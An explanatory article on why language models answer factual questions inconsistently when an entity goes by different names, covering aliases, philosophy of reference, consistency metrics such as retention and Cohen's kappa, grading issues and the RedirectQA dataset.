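# Synonyms, aliases and inconsistent factual answers from language models

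## Names, synonyms and the facts they give access to

Most people, places, medicines and molecules have more than one name. A language model may answer a factual question correctly when it uses one of these names and wrongly when it uses another. The fact is the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from how the model handles the name.

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked Pythia-12B, an open research model from 2023, for David Guetta's occupation, and it correctly answered "DJ". When they asked for the occupation of Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, it answered "actor". Both questions come from RedirectQA, a dataset the researchers built from the alternative titles that Wikipedia redirects to its articles.

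### Terms

An entity is the thing a name refers to, such as a French musician. A surface form is a string that people use to refer to an entity. "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" are two surface forms for the same musician, and a common misspelling would be another. The canonical name is the surface form that a reference source uses as its main label, such as the title of a Wikipedia article. An alias is any other surface form, including birth names, brand names, abbreviations and former names. Names that refer to the same entity co-refer.

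Editors choose canonical names for human readers, and a model may answer more accurately when given a different name. For example, Pythia-12B gave the right sport for one footballer when he was called "Pepillo II", but the wrong one when he was called "José García Castro", the title of his article.

A synonym is a word or phrase with the same, or nearly the same, meaning as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* entry gives "man who has never been married" as the meaning of "bachelor", so the two expressions are synonyms. Philosophers still argue about whether a name like "David Guetta" has any meaning beyond having a bearer. For practical purposes, synonyms are different expressions for the same concept, much as aliases are different names for the same individual.

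A paraphrase can reword a whole question while keeping its meaning, as when someone asks what David Guetta does for a living. Changing only the entity's name is a special case that is convenient for testing because the rest of the question stays the same.

A factual triple expresses a fact as a subject, relation and object, such as (David Guetta, occupation, DJ). A name-swapping test keeps the relation and object, replaces the subject with a different surface form, and checks whether the model still produces the object.

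### Variability and ambiguity

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which names and entities fail to match one to one. Variability means that one entity has several names. One rugby team, for instance, goes by both "New Zealand Maori Rugby" and "Māori All Blacks". Ambiguity means that one name can refer to several entities. "Obama" may refer to Barack or Michelle, and "Oxford" may refer to a city or a university.

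They put a number on each. For ambiguity they use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a name's occurrences that refer to entity i. A name that always refers to the same entity has H = 0. With base-2 logarithms, H would be 1 bit if "Oxford" meant the city half the time and the university the other half.

An entity's variability score is the average difference in spelling between pairs of its names. For each pair, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other is divided by the length of the longer name. Turning "J. M. Coetzee" into "J M Coetzee" takes 2 deletions from 13 characters, which gives 0.15. Turning "The New York Times" into "NYT" takes 15 deletions from 18 characters, which gives 0.83. Because the score measures only spelling, a famous nickname and an obscure pseudonym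 can get the same value, although a model has probably seen the nickname thousands of times and the pseudonym hardly ever.

Inconsistency across aliases is a problem of variability, but ambiguity makes it harder to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two men named Zera Yacob, a seventeenth-century philosopher and a fifteenth-century emperor of Ethiopia. A model that gives the emperor's dates to someone asking about the philosopher may have correct facts about both men but have misidentified which one the question meant. Shortening a name often creates this ambiguity. "Obama" is an alias for Barack Obama, but it can also refer to his wife. Anyone who builds a test therefore has to exclude aliases that also refer to another entity, as Nishida and colleagues did when an alias matched another entity's English label.

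### How a model answers from its weights

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, the numbers set during training, without looking anything up. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain the process for readers with no background in the field, roughly as follows.

1. The model splits the text into tokens, the units it reads. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for the word "Colosseum", and other models split it differently.
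2. It turns each token into a long list of numbers.
3. A stack of layers revises these lists one after another. The list for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state. Within each layer, a component with the name "attention" lets a token's state draw on the states of earlier tokens, and never on later ones.
4. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and takes the next token of the answer from these. It then adds that token to the text and runs again.

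In each run the model has only its weights and the text in front of it.

In the question "What is Jack Back's occupation?", the model computes the hidden states over "Jack Back" without using the word "occupation", because no token can draw on later ones. The earlier words, "What is", give no information about a particular musician, so any such information in those states must come from the model's weights. The states of later tokens then draw on the "Jack Back" states, and the model answers "DJ" or something else.

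These steps don't guarantee that "Jack Back" and "David Guetta" lead to the same stored fact. The two names consist of different tokens, so the two runs start from different numbers, and the model never consults a list of which names refer to the same thing. Training brings the model's states for two names together only as far as this improves its predictions of text. If the training text often mentions Guetta's work beside one name and rarely puts both names in one passage, the model can end up producing the right answer for one name and a guess for the other.

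Language models often come to represent different names for the same entity similarly. Sakata and colleagues found that in Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023, the internal states for an entity's various names grouped together poorly at the input and much better eight layers later. The grouping stayed weak when the names shared little spelling, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia and its other name, "Taugrés".

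Researchers use activation patching to find out which hidden states carry a piece of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting some internal states during one run with states saved from a run on another input, and observing the effect on the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" replaces its counterpart in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that state was sufficient to cause the change.

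### Three reasons for a wrong answer

David Guetta is a DJ, and Jack Back is David Guetta, so Jack Back is a DJ. In symbols, F(a) and a = b imply F(b). A model can go wrong in three places.

- It does not know the fact. It has nothing reliable to offer about Guetta's occupation under any name.
- It does not know that the names co-refer. It has the fact under "David Guetta", and "Jack Back" is a stranger to it.
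- It knows both and fails to join them. Asked directly, it can state the fact and can confirm that the names belong to one person, and it still gets the question wrong when only the alias appears.

"Know" here means only that the model answers correctly when asked for that item directly. With this definition, three questions should distinguish the cases. One is about the fact under the canonical name, one is about whether the two names refer to the same thing, and one is about the fact under the alias. The distinction matters because teaching more aliases will do little for a model that already knows them but does not use them.

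Pythia-12B's correct answer for Guetta's usual name, "DJ", suggests that it had learned his occupation, unless the answer was a lucky guess. There is weak evidence that it lacked the link between his names. It answered "actor" for his other name and also for "Stan Covaleski", a misspelling of the name of the baseball player Stan Coveleski, so "actor" may be its default answer for unfamiliar personal names. Two examples are too few to be confident of this.

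Nishida and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether Pythia-12B could tell if two names refer to the same thing. They asked it, for instance, whether "NYT" is an initialism for *The New York Times*. They also included false pairs, made by altering a letter or substituting a similar entity. The model accepted 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones, for an average accuracy of 52.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

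This result implies that the model barely recognises aliases, which probably understates its ability. A model biased towards answering "no" will reject true pairs whatever it has learned, and a link between two names might help it produce a fact without helping it answer a yes-or-no question about the names. The researchers noticed a mismatch of this kind. The model recognised initialisms and long forms of names about equally well, yet its factual answers survived a switch to a long form much better than a switch to an initialism.

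*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) provides evidence that a model can fail to connect two wordings of a question even when it produced one as an equivalent of the other. The study had a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 paraphrase questions or translate them into another language, then compared its answers to the two versions. The answers disagreed in many cases, including on simple facts. Because the model had written the second version to match the first, a failure to recognise their equivalence is an unlikely explanation. Follow-up analyses led the researchers to attribute the disagreement to the model's understanding of the task varying with its wording.

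Two things limit how far this finding applies to aliases. Ohmer and colleagues changed whole sentences and languages, whereas swapping a name changes only a word or two. The model also wrote the paraphrase in one run and answered it in another, without the original in its context. A person who has just translated a sentence remembers that the two versions match, but the model has to recover the match from its weights. The distinction between not knowing a link and not using it is therefore less clear for the model than for people.

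### Frege's puzzle

Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, recounts philosophers' standard example of someone who doesn't know that two names refer to the same thing. The ancient Greeks mistook the planet Venus for two different stars. They named the one they saw rising in the evening Hesperus and the one they saw rising in the morning Phosphorus.

"Hesperus is Phosphorus" states a discovery in astronomy, while "Hesperus is Hesperus" is uninformative. This difference puzzled the German logician Gottlob Frege. John Stuart Mill had held that a name contributes nothing to a sentence except the thing it stands for. Both names stand for Venus, so on Mill's view the two sentences should mean the same. Frege concluded that a name has both a reference, which is its bearer, and a sense, which is a way of presenting that bearer.

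The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* entry illustrates the puzzle with Lois Lane, who accepts that Superman is strong and denies that Clark Kent is. They are the same man, so one of her answers is false, but she is not being irrational. She could not find a contradiction by examining her beliefs, because she does not know that the two names refer to one man. Someone who can say what David Guetta does but has never heard of Jack Back is in the same position. So conflicting answers under two names do not by themselves show that a model reasons badly or lacks the fact.

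Once Lois learns that Clark Kent is Superman, she no longer has an excuse for giving different facts under the two names. Ohmer and colleagues base their test on this idea. A person who knows that "morning star" and "evening star" are interchangeable should give the same facts about Venus under either name. They also note that when two expressions have the same sense, a speaker can tell without investigation that they refer to the same thing. Similarly, most readers would guess that "J M Coetzee" is a spelling variant of J. M. Coetzee, but nobody could work out from the letters that Jack Back is David Guetta. A model might recognize a spelling variant from the string alone, but it needs to have learned that an alias like Jack Back refers to the same person.

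According to a theory that grew out of work by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan around 1970, a name refers to its bearer through a causal history of use. On this theory, a question about "Jack Back" is about Guetta because of how people have used the name, and "DJ" is the right answer even if the speaker or model associates nothing with it. As Devitt reports, Kripke and Donnellan pointed out that people can refer to Cicero even when all they can say about him is that he was a famous Roman orator, which is true of many men. Many people also credit Peano with axioms that Dedekind discovered, but they are still talking about Peano.

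### When a new name should change the answer

Counting a changed answer as an error assumes that the two names refer to exactly the same thing and that the question depends only on that thing, but sometimes one of these assumptions is false.

The most common mistake is to treat near-synonyms as synonyms. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved Revatio, a brand of the drug sildenafil, for pulmonary arterial hypertension, according to the drug's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*. This condition is Group I in the World Health Organization's classification of high blood pressure in the lungs. "Pulmonary hypertension" is a broader term that covers the other groups as well. For patients whose pulmonary hypertension results from sickle cell disease, the same document includes a warning of serious complications and no finding that the drug is safe or effective. A careful answer about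 Revatio's approved use should therefore change when "arterial" is dropped from the question, but not when the abbreviation "PAH" replaces the full term.

Some questions concern the name itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, "Giorgione was so-called because of his size." The sentence becomes false if "Giorgione" is replaced with the painter's other name, Barbarelli. The choice of name can also change the answer to a question about what somebody believed. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammurabi believed that Hesperus rose in the evening and that Phosphorus did not, though both are names for Venus. A well-informed model should say yes if asked whether he believed Hesperus rose in the evening, and no if asked the same about Phosphorus.

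A former name can refer to the period when it was used. Saint Petersburg was called Leningrad from 1924 to 1991, so a model can reasonably place Leningrad in the Soviet Union and Saint Petersburg in Russia. The river through the city, however, is the Neva under both names. A former name is a fair test of consistency only if the fact in question hasn't changed since the name was in use.

The problem is hardest with medicines, because brands with the same ingredient can have different approved uses. Revatio and Viagra, for example, both contain sildenafil. The table compares the January 2023 label for Revatio with the December 2017 revision of the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Viagra.

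| | Revatio | Viagra |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Pulmonary arterial hypertension, in adults and in children aged 1 to 17 | Erectile dysfunction |
| Usual starting dose for adults, by mouth | 20 mg three times a day | 50 mg as needed, at most once a day |
| With organic nitrates or riociguat | Never | Never |
| With drugs that strongly inhibit the enzyme CYP3A4 and so raise sildenafil levels | Not recommended | Consider starting at 25 mg |
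| With the other brand | Avoid | Not recommended |

Whether "Revatio" and "Viagra" co-refer depends on whether the entity is the substance or the product. Both brands contain the same substance, so a question about nitrates should get the same answer under either brand name and under "sildenafil". They are different products, however, so questions about approved use or dose should get different answers for each brand. A model asked what sildenafil is for should give both uses, erectile dysfunction (Viagra) and pulmonary arterial hypertension (Revatio). If it answered "erectile dysfunction" under all three names, it would be consistent but wrong about Revatio.

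The date of the source also matters. According to an older patient leaflet, *Revatio PPI*, Revatio had not been studied in anyone under 18, but the 2023 label includes children from the age of one. The link between the two brands matters even though they have separate uses. The FDA advises against taking both together because they contain the same drug, or one that acts in the same way, so a patient who asks about Revatio while already taking Viagra needs an answer that connects the two names.

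## How to measure whether answers survive a change of name

A name-swapping test produces pairs of answers, one for each name, and there are two basic ways to compare them. Agreement of answers is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer both times. Agreement of correctness is the share of pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

The two measures give different results when a model is wrong in different ways. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, asked BERT-large, a 2018 model that fills in blanks in sentences, for the same fact in several wordings. They kept the entity's name and changed the rest of the sentence, but the scoring works the same way when only the name changes. Here are three of their examples.

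| Fact | Right answer | BERT-large's answers to three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg |
| Developer of iCloud | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony |
| Creator of Yahoo! Messenger | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft |

The Yahoo! Messenger answers are wrong but agree with each other. The iCloud answers are all different, but they match on correctness because all are wrong.

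Agreement of answers measures whether a model gives the same answer under both names. It needs no answer key, but someone has to decide whether "DJ" and "disc jockey" are the same answer. Agreement of correctness measures whether the two answers are both right or both wrong, so it needs a key and ignores differences between wrong answers. Nishida and colleagues use this second measure and report the pairs with a right answer under the canonical name separately from the rest, a separation their pilot experiment shows to be important.

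### A worked example

For the pilot, Nishida and colleagues took 4,292 facts from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and added aliases from Wikipedia's redirects. This gave 14,489 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair are about the same fact, but one uses the canonical name and the other uses an alias. Pythia-12B's results fall into four groups.

| | Right under canonical name | Wrong under canonical name | Total |
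|---|---|---|---|
| Right under alias | a = 4,285 | c = 608 | 4,893 |
| Wrong under alias | b = 2,821 | d = 6,775 | 9,596 |
| Total | 7,106 | 7,383 | N = 14,489 |

Every measure of correctness for two names comes from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the canonical name | (a + b) / N | 49.0% |
| Accuracy under the alias | (a + c) / N | 33.8% |
| Agreement of correctness | (a + d) / N | 76.3% |
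| Disagreement | (b + c) / N | 23.7% |
| Retention | a / (a + b) | 60.3% |
| Right under both names | a / N | 29.6% |
| Right under at least one name | (a + b + c) / N | 53.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.52 |

Pythia-12B was consistent on 76% of pairs, but the same results show that it lost 40% of its right answers when the name changed. The first figure looks much better because its denominator includes everything the model got wrong. Both answers were wrong in 61% of the 11,060 pairs counted as consistent.

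Retention is the share of pairs answered correctly under the canonical name that are also answered correctly under the alias. Here it is 60.3% of 7,106 pairs, and the remaining 39.7% are losses. Retention excludes the 7,383 pairs that the model got wrong under the canonical name, so gains need a separate figure. The model got 608 of those pairs (8.2%) right under the alias.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Two sets of marks will often match even if they have nothing to do with each other, especially when nearly all the marks are right or nearly all are wrong. In the formula, pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the marks under the two names were unrelated:

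pₑ = (0.490 × 0.338) + (0.510 × 0.662) = 0.503

The first product is the chance that both answers are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Kappa is (0.763 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503), or 0.52. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so Pythia-12B showed about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe the same calculation as "error consistency", a way to compare the mistakes of two different models. In a name-swapping test, the two sets of marks come from one model under two names.

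These figures count pairs, so a fact with ten aliases is counted ten times. Facts have 3.4 aliases on average. The model lost 39.7% of its right answers across pairs, but the share of distinct facts it lost could be higher or lower.

### Why a single score misleads

In a hypothetical example, two models are each tested on 1,000 pairs. Model A answers few questions correctly under the original name, and half of those answers become wrong when the name changes. Model B answers most of them correctly, and a tenth of its correct answers become wrong.

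| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both names | 50 | 810 |
| Right under the canonical name only | 50 | 90 |
| Right under the alias only | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong under both names | 900 | 100 |
| Agreement of correctness | 95% | 91% |
| Retention | 50% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Model A is more consistent when measured by agreement, but Model B is far ahead on retention. Kappa, which is supposed to correct for the difference in accuracy, is the same for both. Retention is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether it is safe to use an unfamiliar name, but accuracy matters too, because a model could get only one fact right and still have perfect retention.

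A model that is always wrong has 100% agreement of correctness, and its retention is undefined because it has no right answers to retain. Goel and colleagues write that two models that are always wrong have a perfect kappa of 1, but the formula gives 0 divided by 0, because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%. Only the share of facts answered correctly under both names, which is 0%, clearly shows the failure.

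A model can answer consistently and still be mostly wrong. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. They also trained a version of BERT-base only to make its answers match. Its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, while its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

### More than two names

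Many entities have five or ten names. One option is to compare every name with every other, which is how Elazar and colleagues handled wordings. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is native to [Y]". They put a subject in place of X and had the model choose Y from a list of possible answers for that relation. A relation with n patterns has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of patterns, and the consistency measure is

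Consistency = (pairs with the same answer) / (number of facts × n(n − 1)/2)

Three wordings make three pairs. If two of the answers match and the third differs, one pair in three agrees, so consistency for that fact is 33%. The same formula can measure name consistency, with n names in place of n patterns.

The measure works only for relations with a single right answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model can give Albania for one wording and Bulgaria for another without contradiction. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revised ParaRel, kept this restriction.

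BERT-large was 48.1% accurate on ParaRel and got 29.5% of facts right under every pattern. Its consistency, the share of its pairs of answers that matched, was 61.1%. Elazar and colleagues also split the facts by whether any pattern had produced the right answer. Consistency was 65.2% where at least one had, and still 48.1% where none had. These figures come from a small model that predates chatbots, and they are now useful mainly as a lesson in measurement.

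In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-4.1 and several sizes of Qwen 3, on reworded questions. They report the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording and the share that it gets right under at least one. They also report a mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings.

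On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote. Its mismatch rate was 13.9%, and its result varied with the wording on 29.7% of questions. Accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The same can happen with names, so equal accuracy under two names is weak evidence of consistency.

Some of those mismatches involve no correct answer. Faghih and colleagues sort results into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a change from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a mismatch. The smallest Qwen 3 model got 0.0% of SimpleQA right under any scoring and still had a mismatch rate of 9.1%. The highest mismatch rate they found with no change in accuracy, 23.1% for Qwen 3 1.7B on another benchmark, probably includes such changes too.

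The number of names also affects the scores. If a model has a 90% chance of being right under each name, independently, it will get 81% of facts right under both of two names, but only 59% under all of five. The share it gets right under at least one name rises as names are added. Faghih and colleagues interpret this share as knowledge that the model has but does not always retrieve. Yet a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions would be right under at least one of five names 97% of the time. Comparisons between entities or models are fair only if they use the same number of names for each.

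*RoParQ* (2025) measures how much a model's accuracy varies across wordings. Its score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, so halving that average adds 1 to the score. A model that is always wrong has no variation, so its score would be infinite.

### Measures that use probabilities

The measures so far use only the model's final answer. If a model is almost evenly split between two answers, a tiny shift can change which comes first. In a two-option example from Goel and colleagues, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 give a different top answer from 0.51 and 0.49, although the two sets are nearly identical. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same top answer as 0.51 and 0.49, although the model is sure in the first case and undecided in the second.

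Their measure, CAPA, replaces observed agreement with the probability that two answers would match if each were drawn at random from its model's answer probabilities. That probability is 0.50 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, so the large apparent difference almost disappears. CAPA then corrects for chance agreement with a formula of the same form as kappa's. It was designed to compare two models on multiple-choice questions, but the arithmetic would also work for comparing one model's answers when the subject of a question goes by two names.

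*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces KaRR, a measure that accounts for aliases by using separate variables for entities and relations and for the text that expresses them. For example, "William Shakespeare", "Shakespeare" and "Swan of Avon" are texts for the same subject, and the answer also has several texts, such as "playwright" and "dramatist". The paper's motivating example is Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model that gave Shakespeare's job as playwright but the Swan of Avon's as boatman.

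For a fact with subject s, relation r and object o, KaRR combines two ratios:

KaRRᵣ = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

KaRRₛ = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

KaRR = √(KaRRᵣ × KaRRₛ)

The numerator, P(o | s, r), is the probability that the model produces any of the answer's names, averaged over the ways of naming the subject and wording the relation. The first ratio divides this by the probability of the same answer when the text gives the subject but leaves the relation open, as in "Shakespeare married a". The second divides it by the probability when the text gives the relation but the subject could be anyone.

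These denominators guard against lucky guesses. A model may answer "French" when asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais simply because his name looks French. "French" is then likely after his name whatever the question, so the first ratio stays low. Such guesses matter especially in name-swapping tests, because an alias may remove the clue and the model may then answer wrongly, even though its earlier right answer was only a guess.

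Dong and colleagues counted a fact as known if its KaRR was above 22. They chose this threshold using 200 facts and GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, so that the share counted as known was about the same as the share human raters judged the model to know. On 410 facts, KaRR had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.22 for a measure based on ParaRel. They also tested false facts, made by replacing the right object with a common wrong one. Using KaRR, 1.9% of these were counted as known, compared with 64.3% when the test was whether the object was among the model's ten most likely answers.

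KaRR is better suited to measuring whether a model has learned a fact than whether it can recall that fact under every name, because averaging can hide an alias that gets poor results. Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.60 after "William Shakespeare" and 0.02 after "Swan of Avon", and the two names have equal weight, so the average is 0.31. If the denominators are 0.01 and 0.005, the ratios are 31 and 62 and KaRR is about 44. That is twice the threshold, so the fact counts as known even though the model would fail almost every time under the nickname. KaRR also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

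For tests of individual names, it would be more useful to report the probability of the right answer under each name separately. Long answers need an adjustment, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) used the average log-probability per token in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, a study of outdated facts. To separate facts that a model lacked from facts that it had but did not give by default, they asked again with a date in the question and kept only the records where the newer answer became likely enough. They kept 28.2% of the records for the smallest of their four models and 66.1% for the model with the most records kept, so a rate based on all records would have mixed missing knowledge with failure to retrieve it. A test of aliases could use the canonical name, or several names, to filter facts in the same way.

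Long answers need a different approach because two paragraphs rarely match word for word. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. It also measured the overlap between the people, places and organisations that the answers mention. The first method can miss factual disagreements, since two biographies can be similar in meaning overall and give different birth years. The second will treat "Jack Back" and "David Guetta" as different people unless someone has merged the aliases first.

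### Answers have aliases too

A grader that has only one name for the right answer will mark its other names wrong. In *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021), a BERT model answered "Tim Cook" when asked for Apple's chief executive, and this counted as an error because the answer key had only "Timothy Donald Cook".

One study added aliases from Wikipedia and Freebase, a database of entities, to the answer keys of three question sets, then graded the same answers again. The score rose by 4.8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on SQuAD. To check that they had not just made the grading too lenient, the researchers reviewed 50 answers from each set that had changed from wrong to right, and judged 50, 48 and 47 of them correct.

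In a name-swapping test, this sort of grading error can look like inconsistency. If a model answers "Timothy Donald Cook" under one name for Apple and "Tim Cook" under another, both answers are right, but a grader whose key lists only the full name will mark the second wrong. Nishida and colleagues avoided much of this by accepting any answer that contained a listed name for the object. That rule can also accept wrong answers, since "he is not a DJ" contains "DJ".

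Adding aliases to the answer key can also introduce mistakes. Si and colleagues found "France" listed as an alias of Paris, so the expanded key accepted it for a question about which city a torch relay started in. Another question asked for Everton football club's nickname, "the people's club". The expanded key also accepted "Everton F. C.", which is a genuine alias but not the nickname.

Many researchers now use a second model to judge whether an answer matches the answer key. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that stricter automatic scoring has exaggerated how much models depend on wording. They gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions for each benchmark. For Gemma-2-9B on a set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across versions was 0.28 when they scored the model's probabilities for the listed options, and 0.005 when a second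 model judged its written answers.

However, a model's accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change. When Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample, 27% of questions did not get the same mark under all 12 versions. This fits with the cancelling gains and losses that Faghih and colleagues observed.

A judge model adds some variation of its own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when judges were asked again which of two answers was better, they changed 14% of their verdicts on average. It recommends three to five repetitions, even with the judge's randomness turned down. Matching a short answer to a key is easier, so the rate there is probably lower, but a test should measure it.

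### Separating the effect of the name from other changes

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. An answer may therefore change by chance when the name changes. Repeating the identical question shows how often answers change when the name stays the same. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers matched. At a low temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 98%. At a temperature of 1.0, these figures fell to 11% and 94%. The larger model gave consistent but wrong answers to about 18% of all questions at the lower temperature.

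A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that accuracy on a college mathematics test varied over 20 identical runs with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed.

Asking each question several times under each name lets you estimate how much disagreement is due to the name. Suppose a model gets a fact right with probability p under the canonical name and q under the alias, and that runs are independent. One answer under each name will disagree in correctness with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers under the same name will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the canonical name and 2q(1 − q) for the alias. Subtracting the average of the two same-name probabilities from the cross-name probability leaves (p − q)², the disagreement due to the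 name.

If p and q are both 0.8, the answers under the two names disagree 32% of the time, and none of that is due to the name. Retention would be 80%, the same as if the model answered twice under one name. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the answers disagree 50% of the time. Random variation accounts for 34 percentage points and the name for 16. The control has to use the same model, questions and settings as the main test. *ConsistencyAI*, for example, ran its control 100 times per model but on only one topic, so the control may not represent the other topics.

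**Rewording the question but keeping the name.** Models also change their answers when the rest of a question changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer across all paraphrases for about 70–85% of multiple-choice questions on average. The remaining 15–30% is similar to the 23.7% disagreement in the Pythia-12B pilot, but the models and question formats are too different for a direct comparison. A researcher can compare the two effects properly by asking about each fact under two names and in two wordings, for a total of four questions. If changing the name causes more disagreement than changing the wording, the model has a particular problem with names. If both cause about the same amount, the model may be sensitive to any change in its input. Nishida and colleagues used two wordings for each relation in RedirectQA and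 found that name effects followed broadly the same pattern in both.

**Using a paired test.** Both names go with the same facts, so the right statistical test compares the answers fact by fact. McNemar's test uses only the pairs where exactly one answer is right. If neither name has an advantage, these should split about evenly between b and c. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For the Pythia-12B pilot it is (2,821 − 608)² / 3,429, or about 1,428. With small counts, an exact version works out the probability as if each pair were a coin toss. A split of 12 to 3, for example, has a two-sided probability of 0.035.

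McNemar's test shows whether accuracy is higher under one name than the other, but it does not test consistency. If changing the name made 1,000 correct answers wrong and 1,000 wrong answers correct, the statistic would be zero.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but in the pilot one canonical answer appears in several pairs. A gap this large would very probably still be significant after correcting for this, but a smaller one might not be. The simplest remedy is to use one alias per fact. Another is to draw random samples of facts, each with all of its names, and see how much the result varies between samples.

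Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation that comes from asking the same question again from the variation that comes from the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison could typically detect a difference between two models only if it was at least 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced this to 2 to 4 points. The same method should help when comparing answers to the same questions under two different names.

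**Checking that the names are interchangeable.** Some pairs of names should produce different answers. Revatio and Viagra, for example, have different approved uses. If 5% of the pairs in a test are faulty like this, they could account for up to 5 percentage points of disagreement. Two names can share a database record and still not be interchangeable. Wikipedia redirects some book titles to their authors, for instance, so Nishida and colleagues kept only 33 categories of redirect, which they selected by hand.

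People should also check a sample of the finished questions. Elazar and colleagues asked graduate students whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases, and included some pairs that were not. The students' judgments matched the intended label for 95.5% of the real paraphrases and 98.3% of the others. When checking names, people should see the whole question, because two names may be interchangeable for one fact but not for another.

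### What a sound test should report

The four counts come first, since a reader can calculate accuracy, retention, agreement and kappa from them. A sound test should also report:

- the exact model, its settings, and the number of names for each entity;
- retention and the share of facts right under every name, with the denominator of each;
- the same measures when the model answers the identical question again, and when only the wording changes;
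- separate results for each kind of alias, because the overall figure depends on the mix of easy spelling variants and hard nicknames that the researchers chose;
- how they graded answers, which aliases of the answer they accepted, and how often a person disagreed with the grade;
- how many name pairs a person checked, and how many of those were faulty;
- a margin of error that treats all the questions about one fact as a group.

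To explain the failures as well as count them, researchers should also ask the model whether the two names refer to the same thing. The answer helps distinguish aliases the model never learned from aliases it learned but did not use.

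## Tests that rename people, places and works

RedirectQA, the source of the Jack Back example, is large enough to show which kinds of alias cause the most trouble. Nishida and colleagues presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

### How Wikipedia redirects supply aliases

Someone who looks up "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" on Wikipedia is taken to the article "Pelé", because the first title is a redirect to the second. Editors often label a redirect with a category for how the two titles are related, such as "from birth names" or "from initialisms". This gives researchers a large stock of aliases that volunteers have sorted by kind.

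Redirects exist to help readers find articles, so many are not aliases. Wikipedia's redirect guidance also recommends them for related words, such as "Symbiont" for "Symbiosis", and for adjectives, such as "Treasonous" for "Treason". Nishida and colleagues sorted the 33 categories they kept into three types.

| Type | Categories | Alias pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 20 | 8,667 | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder |
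| Spelling variants | 10 | 4,928 | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy |
| Typical errors | 3 | 2,884 | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo |

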